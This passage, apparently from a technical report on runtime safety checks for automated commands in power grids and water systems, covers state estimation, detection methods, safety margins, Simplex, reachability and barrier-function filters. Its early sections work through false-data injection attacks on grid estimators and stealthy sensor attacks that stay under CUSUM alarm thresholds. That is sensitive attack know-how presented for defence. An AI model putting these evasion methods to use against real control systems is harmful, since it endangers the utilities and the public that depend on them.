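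In the two-line town, an attacker could choose a *c* of −0.06 radians, which subtracts 60, 30 and 90 MW from the three readings and leaves them at 42, 19 and 60 MW. The residuals are still 1.6, −1.2 and −0.6, but the estimated demand drops from 151 to 61 MW. If the optimizer then proposes to open line 1, the check predicts 61 MW on line 2, which is within that line's 80 MW rating, and releases the command. The actual flow on line 2 is then about 150 MW.

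The attack is difficult to carry out. To build *a*, the attacker needs *H*, which depends on the grid's layout and the impedance of its lines. The layout changes with daily maintenance and unplanned outages, and up-to-date information is normally available only in control centres. The attacker also has to tamper with the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or change the readings on their way to the estimator. The number of meters can be small, though. In simulations on a 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that setting one chosen variable to a false value usually required control of 10 meters.

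They also caution that the DC model becomes inaccurate on large grids, which may limit the attack's effect. An attacker who knows the AC equations and the current estimate can avoid this problem by adding *h*(*x̂* + *c*) − *h*(*x̂*) to the readings. The shifted state then fits the false readings as well as the old state fitted the true ones. Switching the estimator to the AC equations therefore requires the attacker to know more but does not prevent the attack.

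The obvious defence is to protect some of the meters. In the two-line example, an attacker has to change all three readings together, so securing any one meter defeats the attack. A large grid needs many more protected meters. Liu and colleagues list follow-up work that includes a lower bound on how many meters a utility must protect, and indices of how much effort an attacker would need for each target. Another group used knowledge of which states are likely, so that a sudden 60% fall in a town's demand would look suspicious however well the readings agreed.

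Independent sensors help too. A phasor measurement unit directly measures the size and angle of a voltage and records the precise time of each reading. Utilities were already adding these units to make ordinary bad readings easier to detect. They help against an attacker only if their data reach the check by a route the attacker does not control.

Liu and colleagues pointed to another safeguard, the experienced operator who notices that something looks odd. This safeguard weakens as AI systems take over routine decisions.

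### Watching how readings change

State estimation compares many readings at one moment. A monitor can also compare readings over time, since physics limits how they can change. If a flow meter records that a pump has delivered 100 m³ to a closed tank in the past hour, but the level sensor still reads 250 m³, as the stuck sensor did in the tank example, either the sensor or the flow meter is wrong.

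*A Survey of Physics-Based Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues, 2018) reviews monitors that use a system's physical behavior to detect attacks. In its basic form, such a monitor builds a time-series model of an industrial system's sensor readings and looks for departures from it, which may indicate false readings or false commands. A physical check can use the monitor's results as evidence that the readings are fit to use.

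An attacker can still avoid detection by adding a small error to the readings at each step, keeping them close to the system's expected behaviour, as Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues described in 2016. Suppose a monitor predicts a tank's level every minute from the previous reading and raises an alarm when the new reading differs from the prediction by more than 2 m³. Ignoring noise, an attacker who lowers the reading by an extra 1 m³ each minute never triggers the alarm. After two hours, the tank holds 120 m³ more than the sensor shows.

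A detector with memory does better. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method adds up the differences after subtracting a small allowance from each:

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + |*r*ₖ| − *δ*)

where *r*ₖ is the difference at step *k* and *δ* the allowance. With an allowance of 0.5 m³ and an alarm at 10 m³, the same attack is caught after 21 minutes, when the reading is 21 m³ too low. But an attacker who knows the allowance can stay at 0.5 m³ a minute, and the sum never leaves zero. The error then reaches 60 m³ after two hours, half as much as before. A lower allowance would slow the attacker further and produce more false alarms on ordinary days.

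According to the literature review in *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production*, Urbina and colleagues argued for ranking detectors by how much damage an undetected attacker can still do at a given rate of false alarms. On industrial testbeds, they found detectors with memory preferable to those without. The designer of a check can use the damage estimate to decide how much margin to leave. For example, if a tank could gain 60 m³ unnoticed between manual inspections, the check can keep 60 m³ of the tank free.

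The same review covers replay attacks, in which the attacker records normal readings and plays them back while doing something else to the plant. The proposed defense, watermarking, adds small random variations to the control signal, which affect genuine readings but not recorded ones. Other work in the review proves that no detector can find some attacks on linear systems from the measurements. The only defense against those attacks is a different sensor, such as a simple float switch near the top of the tank with its own wire to the pump.

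### The estimator on 14 August 2003

Bad data can occur without an attack. On 14 August 2003, a cascade of failures cut off power across much of the northeastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that the blackout affected 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. The failures began in northern Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy. A regional coordinator, MISO, monitored this grid and its neighbours with a state estimator that normally ran every five minutes. A contingency analysis then used the results to test the grid against the N-1 rule.

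At about 12:15, the estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. A neighbouring utility's 230-kilovolt line was out of service, but the estimator's data showed it as in service because nobody had yet set up the automatic link for that line's status. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had good results from both tools by 13:07. While looking for the fault, the analyst had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and then went to lunch without switching it back on.

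Staff discovered this at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator then failed to solve. At 14:02, a 345-kilovolt line in southern Ohio, Stuart-Atlanta, had touched a tree and tripped. The software did not receive this line's status automatically either, so it was trying to fit readings from a grid without the line to a model that included it. By 15:09, an engineer suspected that the line was out, but an operator mistakenly said that it was in service. Staff got the correct status at about 15:29 by telephoning the neighbouring coordinator. The contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, and both tools were back in full automatic operation by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade started.

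Apart from the manual runs, MISO had no usable results for almost four hours. During that time, Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland, shut down at 13:31, and FirstEnergy lost its Harding-Chamberlin line at 15:05. Later simulations showed that after the second loss, certain further failures would have overloaded lines on FirstEnergy's grid beyond their emergency ratings. MISO did not know this and gave no warning. By about 15:46, the only remedy left was to disconnect at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late.

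Investigators gave more weight as causes to FirstEnergy's own computer failures and to the trees that its lines touched than to the estimator. FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped soon after 14:14, and for more than an hour nobody in its control room realised that the computers were not working properly. The operators trusted their outdated information over what outside callers told them, so an earlier warning from MISO might have made little difference.

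The loss of the Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. It contributed to the blackout only because one missing item of status data stopped the estimator from solving. After FirstEnergy's alarms failed, its system kept collecting valid measurements and passing them to MISO, so much of the evidence was available but unused.

MISO's state estimator at least failed visibly. A check that kept using the last good estimate would have been worse, because from 13:07 to 15:41 it would have tested every command against a model of the grid that still had Eastlake 5 and Stuart-Atlanta in service. A state estimate therefore needs a time stamp and an expiry time, and a check should withhold commands once the estimate has expired.

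### Ratings and generator models

Breaker positions change by the hour, but equipment ratings and generator models change more slowly, and errors in them can last for years. Investigators of the 2003 blackout found that some of FirstEnergy's operating limits were inaccurate, so even a check that enforced those limits perfectly would have let unsafe commands through.

The best recent evidence on generator models concerns inverter-based resources, which are solar farms, wind farms and batteries that connect to the grid through power electronics. Software settings largely determine how they respond when voltage or frequency is disturbed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, has studied ten large disturbances since 2016 in which these plants unexpectedly cut their output. NERC (2025) put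 the total loss of output at nearly 15,000 MW and listed poor models and study practices among the contributing causes.

NERC also asked plant owners for their actual settings and compared data for 150 plants with the models that planners use for the whole interconnected grid.

| Setting | Grid-wide model matches the reported field setting |
|---|---|
| Frequency response switched on or off | 87% |
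| Strength of the response to high frequency | 30% |
| Voltage at which low-voltage ride-through starts | 27% |
| Voltage at which high-voltage ride-through starts | 37% |

Ride-through is the mode in which a plant tries to stay connected during a disturbance. For the low-voltage ride-through threshold, the model data owners entered agreed with their own model files 93% of the time, but those files matched the field settings only 38% of the time. Comparing one database with another would have missed most of the errors. The survey itself may explain some of the mismatch, because many owners did not have the data and relied on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the forms.

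These settings matter in the seconds after a fault and have little effect on the settled flows that a power flow calculates. They still affect N-1 checks. If a check assumes a solar farm will stay connected when a nearby line fails, but the farm's settings disconnect it, the calculated flows after the failure will be wrong.

The survey also found that about two-thirds of the protection settings did not use the inverters' full capability, so a plant may disconnect in conditions that its hardware could survive. At 20% of the plants, the owners limited reactive power in proportion to active power, at a power factor of 0.95. A 100 MW plant with this limit can supply about 33 Mvar at full output but only about 3 Mvar when it is producing 10 MW. A check that used the inverters' larger hardware capability from a data sheet might overestimate the voltage support that the plant would provide.

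NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), a May alert, says that existing planning studies had not predicted the large disturbances and that NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards. It asks owners to ensure that firmware updates do not reset a plant's controls to factory values. Owners had to reply to the alert but face no penalty for ignoring its advice. *IBRWG Update* (2026), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, traces four disturbances on the western grid in 2024 to causes such as poorly tuned controls and firmware resets, rather than to basic limits of the equipment.

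In February 2026, the US energy regulator, FERC, approved new standards that will be binding and that distinguish verifying a model from validating it. *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (FERC, 2026) defines verification as confirming a model's structure and parameters against the documents for the equipment and its settings, and validation as comparing the model's results with measurements. Planners must compare their system models with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 months. The standards exempt older plants from supplying the most detailed type of model if their manufacturers no longer support one. Several grid operators objected to this exemption, but FERC kept it, partly because the stress tests needed to build such a model could endanger the grid.

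Two years is a long interval between validations for a check that may release commands every few minutes. The check can validate itself after each command by comparing the flow it predicted with the flow the meters then show. This will expose a wrong reactance or a worn pump within days, but it won't reveal how a solar farm would behave in a fault that has not happened.

Knowing the state of a grid also requires a model of demand. The American Public Power Association (2026), summarising NERC's annual review, reports two occasions in 2025 when data centres cut their own consumption by more than 1,000 MW. A grid model that treats data centres as steady loads would not have shown either drop.

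Research on AI in power systems has mostly avoided these difficulties. Xie's *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems* finds that researchers often validate safety on limited offline data or idealised simulations, and pay too little attention to topology changes, communication delays, failed sensors and manipulated data. But TwinGridShield's developers did measure its error rates under model mismatch.

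### How much margin to leave

Some error will remain after all this, so a check has to stop short of the real limit. Take line 2 with its rating of 80 MW, and suppose that the true flow can exceed the predicted flow by up to 10%. The highest prediction that the check can safely accept is

80 / 1.10 = 72.7 MW

because a true flow 10% above that is exactly 80 MW. The check must reject any command with a higher predicted flow. In general, with a rating *R* and a largest underestimate *ε*, measured as a fraction of the prediction, the limit is *R* / (1 + *ε*).

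With this margin, the optimizer cannot use 7.3 MW of the line's capacity, or about 9%, even when the prediction is exactly right. The check will therefore reject many safe commands with predictions between 72.7 and 80 MW. The town could safely lose either line at a demand of up to 80 MW, but now it can do so only up to 72.7 MW, and any demand above that needs a local generator, a battery or a new line. Better data that cut the largest underestimate from 10% to 5% would raise the limit to 76.2 MW and restore almost half of the lost capacity.

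Choosing the percentage is harder than applying it. Suppose the demand reading can be 3% too low, the reactance data can cause an error of 4%, and the flow model can add 5%. If all three errors occur together, the true flow is about 12.5% above the prediction and the limit falls to 71.1 MW. If the errors are random and independent, an engineer can combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares, about 7%, which gives a limit of 74.7 MW. The higher limit relies on independence, which is a strong assumption when one faulty database may supply several of the inputs.

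Past errors can also be a poor guide to future ones, because the error can grow with demand. On line 2 alone, the DC equations underestimate the loading in megavolt-amperes by about 1% when the town draws 75 MW and by about 5% when it draws 150 MW. A utility that measured the error on days of low demand would set too small a margin for days of high demand, when the margin matters most.

The margin should grow as the state estimate ages. If the town's demand can rise by 1 MW a minute, demand may be 5 MW higher than a five-minute-old estimate, and the limit falls to (80 − 5) / 1.10, or 68.2 MW. After an hour, the limit is 18 MW and the check rejects nearly everything. An operator can use this calculation to set the expiry time.

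No sensible safety margin can cover the error caused by wrong information about a breaker's position. In the battery example, the check predicted a flow of 37 MW on line 2, but the true flow was 110 MW, about three times as much. To be safe against that error, the check would have to reject any prediction above 26.7 MW, giving up two-thirds of the line's capacity. Adding a second, independent signal from the breaker on line 1 costs far less than losing that capacity.

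## Checking actions whose effects build up over time

The margins in the previous section cover errors in the check's estimate of the system's current state. A check also has to allow for the time equipment takes to respond, as with the slow shut-off in the first tank example.

Suppose now that the 500 m³ tank has no outflow and its pump keeps delivering 200 m³/h for six minutes after a stop command. This adds 20 m³, so the check has to send the command by the time the tank holds 480 m³. A check that tested only the current level would accept 490 m³, and the tank would overflow by 10 m³.

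Predicting only the next state doesn't solve the problem. If the check runs once a minute, the pump adds 3.3 m³ between runs, so at 490 m³ the predicted next level is 493.3 m³, which also passes. The check has to stop the pump while doing so can still keep the level within the limit. With one decision a minute, that means stopping it at any reading above 476.7 m³.

The condition that matters is whether the tank stays inside its safe set. If *q* is the flow in cubic metres an hour and six minutes is 0.1 hours, a running pump is in the safe set when

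*V* + 0.1 × *q* ≤ 500

At full flow this allows levels up to 480 m³, and at half flow up to 490 m³, so the level alone doesn't fully describe the tank's state. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives the general property, control invariance, which means that from every state in the set, at least one permitted input keeps the system in the set. With such a set, a check only has to make sure that each action leaves the system inside it, and doesn't have to predict the whole future. Finding the set is the hard part, and the methods below do it in different ways.

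### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, combines two controllers. The advanced controller performs well but has not been proved safe. The fallback controller is simpler, and its designers have proved that it can keep the plant within limits from certain states, called recoverable states. A switching rule determines which controller runs the plant.

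In each control period, the rule checks the advanced controller's proposed action against the present state. It hands control to the fallback if the action could break a limit before the next decision or leave the plant in an unrecoverable state by then. For the tank, the fallback stops the pump. With 470 m³ in the tank, another minute at full flow leads to 473.3 m³, where stopping the pump would still keep the tank within its limit, so the rule allows it. With 478 m³, another minute would lead to 481.3 m³, where stopping the pump would be too late, so the fallback takes over immediately and the level ends at 498 m³.

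If the plant starts in a recoverable state, this rule keeps it within limits however badly the advanced controller behaves. Proving this doesn't require analyzing the advanced controller, so the design suits a neural network. The proof assumes that the plant model and state estimate are accurate and that the fallback works as its designers proved. A weak fallback can recover the plant from few states, so the rule will often interrupt the advanced controller sooner than it would need to with a better fallback.

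Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, the practice of monitoring an untrusted controller during operation and overriding it when necessary. *Runtime-Assurance for AI* (de Niz, 2020), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes an "enforcer" that replaces unsafe actions. Designers have to prove that the plant can still recover from anything that goes wrong between two of the enforcer's samples. The enforcer also has to act by a deadline if the untrusted controller has produced nothing. In the tank example, a three-minute delay in delivering a correct stop command adds 10 m³.

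### Reachability analysis

A switching rule needs a way to predict where an action could lead. Simulation follows one course of events, while reachability analysis computes every state the plant could reach, given a model of the plant and ranges for its current state and each disturbance.

Suppose the tank holds between 395 and 405 m³, the pump delivers between 95 and 105 m³/h, and the town draws between 20 and 60 m³/h. After an hour, the tank holds at least 395 + 95 − 60 = 430 m³ and at most 405 + 105 − 20 = 490 m³. If the pump then receives a stop command, up to 8.5 m³ more accumulates, for a maximum of 498.5 m³. The command to run the pump passes the check because no combination of values in these ranges can make the tank overflow. A simulation using only the middle values would have given 460 m³, without showing the worst case.

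The exact set of reachable states usually has a complicated shape, so software encloses it in simple shapes such as boxes or balls. The enclosure also contains states that the plant can't reach, which makes the check err towards rejecting safe actions, often more so the further ahead it predicts.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from the states that break a limit and works backwards to find all the states from which nothing can prevent a violation. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set, so this method rejects the fewest safe actions. Schoellig and colleagues explain that it stores its results on a grid of points covering all the state variables, and that the computing resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and ten need 10²⁰. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via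 Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) treats the exact calculation as infeasible for a drone with ten state variables. Feng (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, trained neural networks on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions, but a network only approximates the safe set, and an error can cause the check to accept an unsafe action.

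Power engineers have mostly used the forward method with enclosures. According to *Beyond Binary Controllability* (2026), they use it mainly for stability assessment and formal verification. For example, Maiti and Dey (2024) used reachability analysis in *Smart Grid Security* to verify a trained agent that triggers grid protection during cyberattacks. They then deployed the agent on simulated grids of 14, 37 and 39 buses.

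Reachability analysis may now be fast enough to run before each command. In *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation*, Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues (2026) took about 0.1 seconds to compute the states that a 39-bus test grid could reach over several seconds. They used balls to bound the oscillating parts of the grid's behaviour and intervals to bound the non-oscillating parts. The guarantee covers only their simplified linear model, so they compared its results with a detailed simulation.

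### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids computing reachable states at all. It is a function *h* of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, together with a limit on how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The constant *γ* sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. If the condition always holds, *h* never falls below its starting value times e^(−*γt*). This bound stays positive, so the system never crosses the edge.

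For a tank whose pump responds immediately, let *h* = 500 − *V*, the remaining space, and let *γ* be 2 per hour. Since *h* falls at the rate of the net inflow, the condition becomes

net inflow ≤ 2 × (500 − *V*)

The net inflow may be at most 100 m³/h when the tank holds 450 m³ and at most 20 m³/h when it holds 490 m³. It must be zero when the tank is full.

A safety filter built on this condition changes the proposed action as little as possible. If an optimizer proposes an inflow of 150 m³/h when the stored volume is 450 m³ and there is no outflow, the filter reduces the inflow to 100 m³/h. With several inputs, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the proposal. For many systems, this search is a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.

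The calculation takes little computing power, but it requires a suitable *h*, which Schoellig and colleagues note is generally difficult to find for nonlinear systems. The resulting safe set is also usually smaller than the largest possible one, so the check can restrict actions that are still safe. For example, with the slow pump at full flow and 450 m³ in the tank, the pump could safely run for another nine minutes, but the condition above would already halve the flow.

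A badly chosen *h* is more dangerous. Suppose an engineer keeps *h* = 500 − *V* for the slow pump but raises *γ* to 20 per hour to avoid interruptions. The filter then allows the full 200 m³/h up to 490 m³, and the tank overflows. To prevent this, *h* has to include the water that will arrive after a stop command. Power grids have the same difficulty, because a new setpoint usually acts on frequency or voltage through several controllers in a row. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) uses higher-order barrier functions, which also limit how fast the rates of change can change.

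### The microgrid study

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) combined a barrier function with Simplex in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. A microgrid is a small network with its own power sources that can run connected to the main grid or on its own (islanded). They used RTDS, a real-time grid simulator used in the power industry, to model a microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery.

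A neural network controlled the voltage of the solar panels' inverter. The fallback was a droop controller, a standard device that adjusts voltage in proportion to the power it measures. The main component of the inverter's output voltage had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kilovolts. The controllers acted every 3.2 milliseconds, the longest step the RTDS simulator allowed.

The team first proved the fallback safe by finding a barrier certificate, a function *h* that is negative in every unsafe state and meets a condition like the one above while the fallback is in control. They then needed a rule for the neural network's actions. Computing the reachable states every 3.2 milliseconds would have been expensive, so they predicted *h* one step ahead with a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates from the present rates of change:

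*ĥ* = *h* + *h*′*η* + *h*″*η*²/2 + …

Here *η* is the length of the step, and the derivatives depend on the proposed action. The switching experiments used terms up to fourth order. The team calculated the largest error *λ* that the omitted terms could cause anywhere in the operating range. They also calculated how far each state variable could move in one step, and shrank the operating range by that amount so that the error bound would hold throughout the step.

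The fallback takes over if *ĥ* − *λ* ≤ 0 or if the state is outside the smaller range. The network regains control once *h* would stay positive for a chosen number of steps at its present rate of change and a similar condition on the operating range is met.

The published proof has a small gap. The rule evaluates *ĥ* at the end of the step, but the proof treats that value as the minimum over the whole step. In principle, *h* could dip below zero and recover before the step ends. This probably doesn't matter over 3.2 milliseconds, but a designer who copies the rule for a slower plant should test the whole interval.

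To measure how early the rule switches to the fallback, the team replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the fallback took over after an average of 127.4 steps, about nine milliseconds before the voltage would have crossed the limit at an average of 130.2 steps. The average voltage at the switch was 0.4921 kilovolts, only 0.46% below the limit of 0.4944, so the advanced controller could still use most of the permitted range. In the conference version, Damare and colleagues also tried a barrier certificate learned by a neural network and verified by a solver, and it switched after 128.1 steps.

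The team tested three configurations. The settling times below are averages over 100 runs, with both controllers starting from the same states, and the rule never triggered in those runs. For the last column, they searched 100,000 starting states for small changes that would make the network propose an unsafe action.

| Configuration | Terms in *h* | Settling time, network | Settling time, fallback | Failures found |
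|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-connected, solar | 41 | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 8 |
| Islanded, solar and diesel | 67 | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 6 |
| Islanded, solar, diesel and battery | 92 | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 5 |

The network broke the voltage limit from all 19 failure states when it ran alone, but from none of them with Simplex. It regained control after 7 to 19 steps on average, depending on how cautious the return condition was. The team also retrained the network while the fallback was in control. After retraining, the network no longer failed from any of the 19 states under the two more cautious return conditions, but it still failed from some under the least cautious one.

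Nineteen cases are too few to establish a failure rate, so most of the assurance comes from the proof, which assumes that the plant model is exact. The team's model closely matched the simulator. Its average voltage differed from the simulator's by 0.04% to 0.12%, and the largest difference was 0.21%. A real microgrid with ageing parts could differ from the model by more than the 0.46% gap at which the rule switched, and the rule has no allowance for this. Damare and colleagues left noise and other uncertainty to future work, and kept the battery in discharging mode because switching to charging would change the equations.

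### Keeping a grid's frequency within limits

*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of barrier functions on a larger grid. The test concerns grid frequency, which falls when demand exceeds generation. It added a filter to the controls of inverters at solar farms, batteries and similar plants. The filter corrects the inverter's ordinary power command, but the method would be the same for checking an AI's proposals.

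An ideal filter would need data from the whole network. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese derived an approximation that runs separately at each inverter and uses only the local frequency and its rate of change. They tested it in a detailed simulation of a 39-bus grid with five generators and five inverter plants, where demand suddenly rose by 525 MW in total. The filters kept the frequency at every inverter bus within the required 0.07 Hz of the nominal 60 Hz. Without them, it left that range at several of these buses. The result was the same after they replaced two more generators with inverters.

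When the inverters' output was capped, two of the filters required more power than was available, and the frequency at one bus fell below the limit. A barrier condition is useful only if the equipment can meet it, so the check must account for each plant's current reserve. Filters with a time constant of up to about 0.012 seconds kept the frequency within limits, but slower ones allowed violations. These violations appeared earlier in the detailed simulation than in the simplified model, so a designer who tested only the simplified model might have chosen a filter that was too slow.

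### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter needs only a small, simple safe set, such as "pump off, level below 500 m³". Before allowing an action, it searches for a plan that starts with that action and ends in the safe set.

In the version that Schoellig and colleagues describe, the filter uses the present state, the proposed input and the plant model to search for a plan, which is a sequence of inputs over a fixed number of steps. The plan must follow the model, stay within every limit at each step, and end in the small safe set. The filter picks the qualifying plan whose first input is closest to the proposed one. If a qualifying plan can start with the proposed input, the filter passes that input unchanged.

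The filter then keeps the rest of the plan as a backup. In *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), if the next search fails, the system follows the backup plan from the previous step. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) extends the approach to nonlinear systems. Its filter repeats the search over a shorter horizon until the plant reaches the small safe set.

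Suppose the slow pump is running at full flow with 470 m³ in the tank, and the filter decides every two minutes whether to let it continue. Two more minutes would add 6.7 m³ and stopping would add another 20 m³, bringing the total to 496.7 m³. The filter lets the pump continue and stores the plan to stop it afterwards. At the next decision, the tank holds 476.7 m³. Running for another two minutes before stopping would bring it to 503.3 m³. No safe plan starts with running the pump for that long, so the filter follows the stored plan and stops it. The tank ends up with 496.7 m³, as predicted.

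If the model is correct, every action the filter releases always leaves at least one safe plan available. The engineer doesn't have to work out the large safe set beforehand, but the filter needs more computation during operation. The search is a quadratic program if the model is linear and the limits are simple. For a nonlinear plant the search is harder, and a solver may not finish it in time.

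The filter can also fail if the system deviates even slightly from the model's assumptions, as Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions*. If the pump delivers slightly more than expected, the tank may reach a state from which no plan satisfies every limit, so the search fails. Wabersich and Zeilinger add a second optimization that permits violations but penalises them. It always has a solution, and it steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

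Model predictive shielding, a simpler variant, simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed fallback controller instead of searching for a plan. It releases the action if the simulation stays within limits. This rejects some actions that a different plan could have made safe. It is probably the easiest of these methods to introduce at a water or cooling utility that already has a trusted simulator, because the utility's engineers don't have to develop any new mathematics.

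### Why power grids are harder

The tank's state has two variables, its level and its flow. According to *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026), a detailed model of a realistic transmission network can easily have tens of thousands of state variables. The test systems used so far have been much smaller.

| Method | Size of system | What the result covers |
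|---|---|---|
| Simplex with a barrier certificate | Microgrid with three power sources, ten state variables | Real-time simulation by Damare and colleagues; the proof assumes an exact model |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid of points | Out of reach at ten state variables | Exact method only; Feng reports learned approximations for up to 80 dimensions |
| Reachability with enclosures | 39 buses | Simplified linear model, in the work of Ajeyemi and colleagues |
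| Barrier filter for frequency | 39 buses | Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese designed it on a simplified model and tested it in a detailed simulation |
| Barrier filter with reachability | 39 buses | Full network equations, in the work of Albustami and colleagues |
| Predictive safety filter | Numerical examples | Recovery method by Wabersich and Zeilinger |

Some of these results involve smaller models than their bus counts suggest. The simplified model behind the frequency filters uses an angle, a speed and a mechanical power for each of five generators, minus one reference angle, so it has only 14 state variables.

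Simplifying the grid model also removes quantities that the check may need. Albustami and colleagues note that the usual reduced models eliminate the voltages at most buses, so a filter built on them can't enforce voltage limits. Their method keeps the full network equations and enforces limits on both frequency and voltage. A separate reachability calculation then certifies the grid and filter together for a given range of disturbances. Earlier work handled grids of about 30 buses without simplifying the model, but didn't include a safety filter. The new method still applies only between switching events, such as a controller hitting its limit. *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems* (2025) finds only a few methods that compute reachable states for grid models with switching.

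Grids also combine very fast and very slow behaviour. Electrical transients and inverter controls act within milliseconds, generator speeds change over seconds, and operators revise schedules over minutes or hours. Simulating one hour in steps of 3.2 milliseconds would take more than a million steps, so engineers normally model the fast and slow parts separately, assuming the fast part settles before the slow part changes. Dall'Anese and colleagues say these time scales sometimes overlap in modern grids, partly because inverters respond so quickly, and the overlap makes separate models less reliable.

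Heat is one of the slow effects. Suppose a line's conductor is at 60°C, its limit is 80°C, and an overload would eventually bring it to 100°C. With a time constant of 15 minutes, the temperature after *t* minutes is

*T* = 100 − 40 × e^(−*t*/15)

and it reaches the limit after about ten minutes. An optimizer could safely overload the line for five minutes while a generator starts, but a check that compares only the settled flow with the line's continuous rating would reject the command.

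Some protection settings also include a time delay. Maiti and Dey list settings for a 60 Hz grid that disconnect generators after nine minutes at 59.4 Hz, after 30 seconds at 58.4 Hz and immediately at 57.5 Hz. A check therefore needs to predict how long a deviation will last as well as how large it will be.

A steady-state check can miss fast effects and so accept an unsafe action. Suppose the power station and two lines from the earlier example feed a large grid that holds its own voltage and frequency. The station sends 450 MW, and an optimizer proposes opening line 1. With the voltages at both ends fixed, line 2 can carry up to 500 MW, so the power flow equations have a solution, in which the angle across the line rises from 17° to 64°. Assume line 2 can also carry the 450 MW without overheating.

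When line 1 opens, the generator can't jump to the new angle. The angle is still small, so line 2 at first carries much less than 450 MW. The turbine stays at full power, so the generator speeds up and is still turning too fast when it reaches 64°. Past 64°, the line draws more than 450 MW and slows the generator, but only up to 116°, where the electrical power falls below 450 MW again. If we treat the station as a fixed voltage behind the line and ignore damping, the generator gains about 3.6 times as much energy on the way to 64° as the line can absorb between 64° and 116°. The generator therefore swings past 116° and loses synchronism with the grid, and protective relays disconnect it.

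Under these assumptions, opening line 1 is safe only if the station is sending less than about 400 MW, but the steady-state equations would allow it up to 500 MW. To reject the command, the check has to simulate the first seconds after the switch or use a transfer limit that engineers have derived from such simulations.

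## What happens when an action is rejected

A pump, generator or battery keeps running after a check rejects a command, so the designer has to decide in advance what the equipment will do next. The check can do nothing, hold the last setpoint, substitute the nearest action that would pass, hand over to a fallback controller or refer the decision to a person. Each response has physical effects, so it needs the same test as the rejected command.

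Suppose the 500 m³ tank holds 450 m³, the town draws 60 m³/h and the pump delivers 60 m³/h. An optimizer proposes 200 m³/h for the next hour, which would bring the volume to 590 m³. We ignore the pump's slow shut-off this time.

| Response | Pump rate | Volume after an hour | Same, if the town's draw falls to 20 m³/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setpoint | 60 m³/h | 450 m³ | 490 m³ |
| Nearest admissible action | 110 m³/h | 500 m³ | Overflows after 33 minutes |
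| Fallback that aims for 400 m³ | Off until the tank reaches 400 m³ | 400 m³ | 430 m³ |

After a command is rejected, doing nothing leaves the local controller with its existing target. This has the same effect as holding the last setpoint, unless the previous command has an end time. If a battery is charging at 20 MW until 6 a.m. and the check rejects the next command, doing nothing ends the charging at 6, while holding the last setpoint continues it into the morning peak.

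Asking a person is never a complete response, because something has to run the pump until the answer comes.

### The nearest admissible action

This response keeps as much of the proposal as possible. If *u* is the proposed action and *A*(*x*) the set of admissible actions in state *x*, the check sends

*u*′ = arg min ‖*v* − *u*‖²  over all *v* in *A*(*x*)

which is the admissible action *v* with the smallest squared distance from *u*. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, use this form and count an action as safe only if some later sequence of actions can keep the system within its limits. They also assume that the admissible set is convex, so that there is exactly one nearest action.

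Replacing a rejected action with the nearest admissible one suits a single quantity such as a pump rate, but it can go wrong when a proposal combines several actions that depend on each other. Suppose a town draws 70 MW through its only working line, which is rated at 80 MW. An optimizer proposes to charge a battery at 40 MW and run a local generator at 40 MW, which would leave the flow on the line unchanged. But the generator can produce only 10 MW today. The nearest admissible action charges the battery at 20 MW and runs the generator at 10 MW, which loads the line to its 80 MW limit. Rejecting the whole proposal would have been better, because the flow would have stayed at 70 MW.

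Which safe action is closest to the rejected one can also depend on the units. A flow difference of 3 m³/h counts for more than a pressure difference of 1 bar, but the same flow difference in litres per second is 0.83, which counts for less. An engineer therefore has to choose weights that reflect how much each change matters. For switches, there may be no sensible measure of distance, since opening breaker 7 is not a milder version of opening breaker 6.

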